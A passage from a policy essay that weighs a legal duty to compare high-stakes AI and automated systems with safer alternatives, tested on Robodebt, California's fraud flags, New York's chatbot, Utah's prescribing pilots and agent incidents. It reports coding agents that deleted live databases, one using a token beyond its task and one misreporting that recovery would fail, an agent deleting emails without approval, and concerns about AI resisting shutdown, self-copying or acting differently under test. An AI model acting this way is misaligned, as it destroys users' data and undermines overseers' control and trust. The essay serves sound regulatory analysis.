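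Courts have begun to treat AI systems as products but have seldom tested this rule. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let her claims about the app's design go ahead, and the parties settled in January 2026. Even at trial, the outcome might not have depended on whether there was an alternative, because Florida's highest court has refused to make claimants prove that one existed.

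A Florida jury came closer in August 2025, when it held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla could have stopped the system from working on roads it wasn't designed for. That restriction is similar to giving an AI agent narrow permissions. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict may persuade other companies to limit what their systems can do, but it came six years after the crash.

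### Why the question sometimes changes the outcome

| Law | Who has to prove the point about alternatives? | Can a non-AI option count? | Can anyone stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR necessity test | The organisation using the data | Yes, if it is less intrusive | Yes, a regulator or court |
| AI Act rights assessment | Nobody | The text doesn't ask | Not for a missing comparison |
| US employment discrimination | The applicant | Yes, if it serves the employer's needs | Yes, a court |
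| Product liability | Usually the injured person | Rarely, because it is a different product | Courts mostly award damages |

Whether a less harmful means would do mattered most in the cases about faces and fingerprints. The law already treated the data as sensitive, so the company couldn't simply weigh it against convenience. Anyone could name a cheaper option, such as a badge or a fob, without an expert report. And a regulator or court could order the company to stop. In the Bunnings case, the data was also sensitive and the company could also be ordered to stop, but there was no obvious substitute, and the company largely won.

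These laws would barely apply to an AI purchasing agent, because it handles little personal data and doesn't sort people into groups. It could harm other organisations by paying the wrong supplier or corrupting shared records, but they have no protected interest under these laws until they suffer a loss. An AI law would have to create that interest by listing serious, irreversible harm to outsiders as a reason to require a comparison with non-AI alternatives.

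It would also have to make the cheaper option easy to name. Few people know what could replace an agent that reconciles invoices, whereas everyone knows what a badge is. A regulator could publish a short list of ordinary methods for each common task, with typical costs and error rates, and the law could make that list the starting point:

> If the regulator has listed a non-AI method for a task, a deployer may not use a high-stakes AI system for that task until the deployer shows, by a trial or records of past use, that the listed method would not meet the need well enough.

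The word "sufficiently" comes from the Marseille judgment, and it prevents a company from rejecting clerks simply because they are slower than a machine. The requirement for a trial or records comes from the case of the Romanian owners' association, which could show that it had already tried an entry system.

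## Testing the duty on actual AI deployments

An alternatives duty is worth imposing only if it would have changed decisions that went badly. Four questions about each of six automated systems from 2015 to 2026 provide a rough test. Would the duty have applied? Did anyone know of a safer option? Would an honest comparison have shown that it was safer? Could anyone have enforced the duty before the harm occurred? The answer to the last question depends mostly on whether the deployer has to examine the options, give reasons for rejecting a better one, or prove that no better one exists.

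Five of the systems are well known because they failed, so they can't show how many good systems the duty would have delayed. Utah's prescribing pilot, which has no known serious failures, provides a little evidence on that question.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and recovered supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. Staff had previously investigated suspected overpayments by hand, for instance by asking an employer for payslips. Robodebt removed most of that work. Software compared the income people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person sent no further evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

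Averaging a year's income across fortnights gave the wrong fortnightly earnings for anyone with irregular work. A person who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the fortnights on benefits. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to the news agency AAP.

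A duty that covered only AI would have missed Robodebt, because averaging is simple arithmetic. Under the definitions used so far, the scheme would have counted as a non-AI alternative. A drafter should therefore apply the duty to every high-stakes automated decision, and still require the deployer to compare the proposed system with simpler software and human checking.

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later established what officials had known. In a June 2014 minute describing the scheme, the Department of Human Services identified no legal obstacle, according to the lawyers' magazine LSJ. In November 2014, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that Social Services passed the advice on at the time. In January 2015, the human services minister received a brief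 saying the law might need to change. The government put the scheme in that year's budget anyway. The commission's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes a rushed launch and officials who went to great lengths to oblige ministers on a "quest for savings".

The department could have tested the averaging at little cost by running it on 500 old cases for which it already had payslips and counting the false debts. For an honest comparison, it would also have had to admit that checking payslips costs more per case, so some small overpayments weren't worth pursuing.

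A duty only to examine the options would probably have led officials to publish a report that described the savings and left out the legal advice. A duty to give reasons would have required evidence that payslips were unworkable, and a court could have set the scheme aside because the department had no such evidence. A duty to prove the case for automation would probably have stopped the scheme before launch, if someone independent had checked the proof.

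That condition matters because the scheme lasted four years even though it was already unlawful. It was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator, but the government kept using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme survived several official inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. Each decision helped one person but left the method in use. An alternatives duty would have failed in the same way unless a single ruling could suspend the method for everyone.

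### California's fraud flags

California's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, hired the data company Thomson Reuters in December 2020 to check its claims for fraud. On New Year's Eve, the department suspended 1.4 million accounts. By 18 February 2021, it had told 1.1 million people to verify their identities, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. About 409,000 had done so, and the department knew or suspected fraud in 67,000 claims. Another 454,000 people had never opened the email, probably because some were fraudsters with false addresses and others had just missed it. Srinivasan and Laird reported that more than half of the 1.1 million claims were genuine.

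The duty would have applied, because stopping a benefit has a legal effect on the claimant. The department also had a recent warning. The California State Auditor found that in September 2020 it had told Bank of America to freeze 344,000 benefit cards, with no plan for unfreezing those of genuine claimants.

It would have been safer for the department to warn people and give them time to respond before stopping their payments. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office suggested that the department could have made a more "rational" decision than mass suspension without warning, according to ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*. Ordinary software could also have prevented some of the fraud by matching claims against prison records. The department estimated that it had paid $810 million on claims in prisoners' names because it didn't do this regularly.

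The California State Auditor (2021) found that the department didn't measure how well any of its fraud tools worked, so it had no figures to compare. It could have investigated a random sample of 500 flagged claims before suspending the rest. If half of all flagged claims were genuine, the sample would have shown this to within about four percentage points.

Under a duty to examine the options, the department could have written "unknown" and proceeded. A duty to give reasons would have made the decision easy to challenge, but a judge would have ruled after the payments had stopped, so the duty could only have shortened the harm. A duty to prove the case would have blocked the mass suspension until someone had checked a sample.

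The department would object that it faced a real wave of fraud during the pandemic and couldn't wait. That is a fair argument against a six-month review, but it doesn't excuse skipping a check that would take days. An emergency clause could allow short holds on individual payments while requiring the sample before any mass suspension.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its chatbot for small businesses in October 2023, and reporters from The Markup and THE CITY exposed its errors in March 2024. Besides giving landlords wrong advice, it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and it couldn't give the correct minimum wage. Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams admitted the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it running.

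The duty would probably not have covered the chatbot, which made no decisions, moved no money and wasn't a type of system on the EU's high-risk list. But a tenant could lose a home because a landlord believed what it said. A drafter could close this gap by adding official advice about legal rights and duties to the list of covered uses.

The city's existing website was the safer option. After the reports, the city changed the chatbot's warning to tell users to check every answer on that website, according to THE CITY (2024). Users who follow that advice have to do the research the chatbot was meant to spare them. Before launch, the city could have asked the chatbot 50 common questions and had a lawyer mark the answers, which would have taken a day or two.

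A duty to examine the options might have led to that test, but the mayor could have launched the chatbot whatever the result, and his reaction in 2024 suggests he would have. A duty to give reasons would probably have been enough, because the city could hardly have argued that its own website was infeasible. A duty to prove the case would have worked too, though it seems excessive for a chatbot.

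The city's new administration took the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first reports of its errors. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings to close a budget gap, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Nobody has counted how many people acted on its wrong answers. A rule requiring a new comparison with non-AI alternatives when errors came to light would have made the city reconsider the chatbot in 2024.

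### Two agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the application's live database. It then told him that restoring the data wouldn't work, although he recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, Tom's Hardware reports. Keeping test and live data apart was already a well-known option, which software teams had used for decades.

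A worse loss followed on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a password-like credential failed to match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted the live database and its attached backups in nine seconds.

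The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and rebuilt what it could from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered all of the data, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything. The two companies disagree about how avoidable this was. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by type of action. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious.

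This makes PocketOS a hard case for the duty. If asked what the agent could reach, Crane would have said, in good faith, that it was working on test data. His comparison with a human programmer, or with an agent that needed approval for each command, would have rested on the same false belief, so a duty to examine or to give reasons would have changed nothing. A duty to prove the case for automation might have led PocketOS to search for every credential the agent could read, but few legislators would impose that on a small firm for routine coding.

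Railway was in a better position to prevent the loss. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent by software took effect immediately. In the Railway help page *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained this difference to another customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to software commands only after that deletion.

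Both cases therefore suggest a rule for suppliers. Replit and Railway, which were suppliers rather than deployers, each had a familiar, cheap and safer design available. A law could require suppliers to compare their default settings with safer ones whenever they let agents delete data or send money. Without such a rule, thousands of small customers would each have to discover the same hidden danger to meet the duty.

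### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah can temporarily suspend some of its rules so that companies can test AI. In October 2026, it began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions to adults. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of oversight. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, of 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week. The state's contract with Nolla lasts a year, limits the AI to the uses in the proposal, and bars the company from disclaiming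 liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm.

The duty would apply, since a wrong prescription can harm someone's health. The obvious alternative is a short video appointment with a doctor or nurse. It might be safer, but it would cost more and patients might wait longer. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations. That figure would be more informative if we also knew how often two doctors agree with each other and how serious the clinicians' disagreements with the AI were.

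Testing the AI in stages is a sensible way to get this evidence, but small numbers of patients limit what the tests can show. If 500 patients pass through without a serious mistake, the state can be 95% confident only that the AI makes fewer than about six serious mistakes per 1,000 patients. That error rate may be acceptable for prescribing acne cream, but not for prescribing a drug that can kill.

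Utah's earlier pilot shows more clearly how the state compares options. In January 2026, the state let Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions, with a doctor reviewing each one at first. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state, wrote in April that it had heard of the agreement only after the system was live, and asked for an immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time.

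In May, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a comparison in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which is about whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record. The memorandum is much better than the Canadian questionnaires. It compares the AI with how renewals really work, including in busy clinics where a doctor approves requests with little individual review. The office also acknowledged that emergency prescribing is a poor comparison for long-term illness, where an out-of-date record matters most. It recommended removing one class of heart drugs from the AI's list and deleting the company's malpractice waiver.

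All three options in the memorandum keep the AI, and even the "status quo" option means continuing the pilot unchanged. The memorandum notes that Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the last quantity dispensed, without a doctor's approval, and cites this to show that renewals with limited information are normal. Extending that power might also have solved much of the problem, and an alternatives duty would have made the state consider doing so before launch.

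About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A duty to examine the options or give reasons would probably have allowed both pilots, with better paperwork. A duty to prove the case for automation might have delayed them, because the pilots were meant to collect the evidence it requires. A law that requires such proof should therefore allow a small, fully supervised trial.

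### Where the duty would have made a difference

The last three columns show estimates of whether the duty, at each strength, would have prevented most of the harm. For Utah, they show estimates of what would have happened to the pilots.

| Case | Would the duty apply? | Safer option known? | Would an honest comparison show it? | Examine | Give reasons | Prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Only if it covers all automation | Checking payslips | Yes | Unlikely | Possibly, after a lawsuit | Probably |
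| California | Yes | Warning people first, checking a sample | Yes | No | Too late for most | Probably |
| New York | Only if it covers official advice | The city's website | Yes | Unlikely | Probably | Probably |
| Replit | Only if it covers suppliers | Separate test and live data | Yes | Possibly | Probably | Probably |
| PocketOS | Doubtful | Delayed deletion, known to Railway | Not to PocketOS | No | No | Possibly |
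| Utah | Yes | Doctors, pharmacists | Unclear | Allowed | Probably allowed | Perhaps delayed |

The duty works best when the deployer is a public body that already has a slower, safer method and wants to save money. A duty only to examine the options would have prevented little. The law's scope matters as much as its strength, because a narrow definition of AI or of high-stakes use would have excluded most of these cases.

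Private companies also drop safeguards they know about. In December 2025, an AI coding tool at Amazon deleted and recreated a system, causing a 13-hour outage, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder. Engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they didn't. Amazon blames badly set access controls, calls the event extremely limited and says the same mistake could happen with any tool. Even on that account, the company had a safer procedure, and it made peer review mandatory afterwards.

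### Harms a comparison would miss

Agents can surprise even careful users. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for approval. The agent had followed the same instructions for weeks on a small test inbox, so a comparison based on that inbox would have favoured it. On Yue's much larger real inbox, the instruction apparently dropped out of the agent's working memory, and it began deleting emails without approval, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

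Deployers can still plan for surprises in general. SmarterArticles also describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. The rate in any particular office may differ, but a deployer should assume that an agent will sometimes use every permission it has, and compare the options on that basis.

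Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with. The Robodebt commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's weak legal basis. Officials willing to do that would also have hidden an unfavorable comparison with a non-AI alternative. Giving outsiders the underlying material helps more than asking for a better report. The commission recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

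The duty also misses harm that builds up across many small deployments. Suppose 20 landlords each reject 3% of good tenants by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, almost no good tenant will be rejected by all 20. If they all buy the same screening tool, the same 3% may be rejected by every landlord. Each landlord's comparison would accurately show an error rate no worse than before. Only a regulator that can see all 20 files could spot the problem, and it would need the power to review the tool itself.

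### Less autonomous designs and severe risks

The largest possible harms come from highly capable agents that could, for example, carry out cyberattacks on their own or resist being switched off. Clerks and forms are rarely a realistic substitute for such systems, so the more useful comparison is with an AI that has less freedom to act.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risk to people grows with each level of an AI system's autonomy, because mistakes can spread further before anyone intervenes. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between steps that people have written, then calls tools, then decides how many steps to take. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without human limits. They cite a 1980 incident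 in which American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. They favour agents over which people keep some control.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a more radical alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They worry that training an AI to pursue goals, or to imitate and please people, could lead it to deceive its operators or protect itself. Their "Scientist AI" would instead try to understand the world, without having goals of its own in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system could suggest hypotheses to researchers. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another agent's proposed action would cause harm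 and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

One objection to these designs is that they may do less. In the navigation tests by Zhou and colleagues, the strongest model succeeded much more often when it chose its own steps than when it followed a fixed workflow. Human approval also takes time, which matters when a defender has seconds to stop a cyberattack. A system that only answers questions is no longer harmless if someone connects it to software that carries out whatever it suggests. The Scientist AI was a research plan when Bengio and colleagues published it, so a company couldn't have bought one then.

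How much capability a less autonomous design loses depends on the purpose. An AI that proposes experiments for chemists can't run a drug company's laboratory without staff, but it might be enough to find five promising compounds by June. A legislature could make deployers measure the difference:

> Before giving an AI agent the power to take an irreversible action, a deployer shall test the agent without that power and publish what the power adds.

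A deployer has a poor case for granting an AI system a power that adds little. Even when the power adds a lot, the deployer still has to justify the risk, and there isn't enough evidence to do so. Suppose full autonomy is worth an extra $1 billion a year but could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. The less autonomous design is then better if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above one in 10,000. Nobody could use a safety record to establish that the chance is lower, because 95% confidence would require about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

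Almost every such case would therefore depend on who has the burden of proof. The developer could deploy the agent if critics had to prove the danger, but not if the developer had to prove safety to that standard. A regulator could avoid both extremes by asking for proof on testable points, such as whether the agent can copy itself to outside computers and whether operators can cut off its access while it is working. Passing these tests wouldn't rule out a catastrophe, particularly if the agent behaved differently when it recognised a test.

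The duty would also have to cover the developer. Only the developer can build a less autonomous version, and it may run its most capable agents inside the company long before any customer gets one. Lawsuits after a catastrophe would be little use, so a regulator would have to approve these systems in advance. Advance approval is more practical for these systems than for ordinary deployments because few companies can build them, so the regulator would have few applications to review.

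The remaining objection is that rivals may not wait. Restraint by one company still helps if each company's agents are a separate source of danger. If ten companies each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6% a year, and it falls to 8.6% if one of them stops. Restraint helps less if customers and researchers move to a rival that takes more risks. A government can reduce that problem by applying the same rule to every company that sells in its market, wherever it is based. It can't easily regulate an agent that a foreign company uses only in its own laboratories. That would take an agreement between governments and a way to check that each was keeping it.
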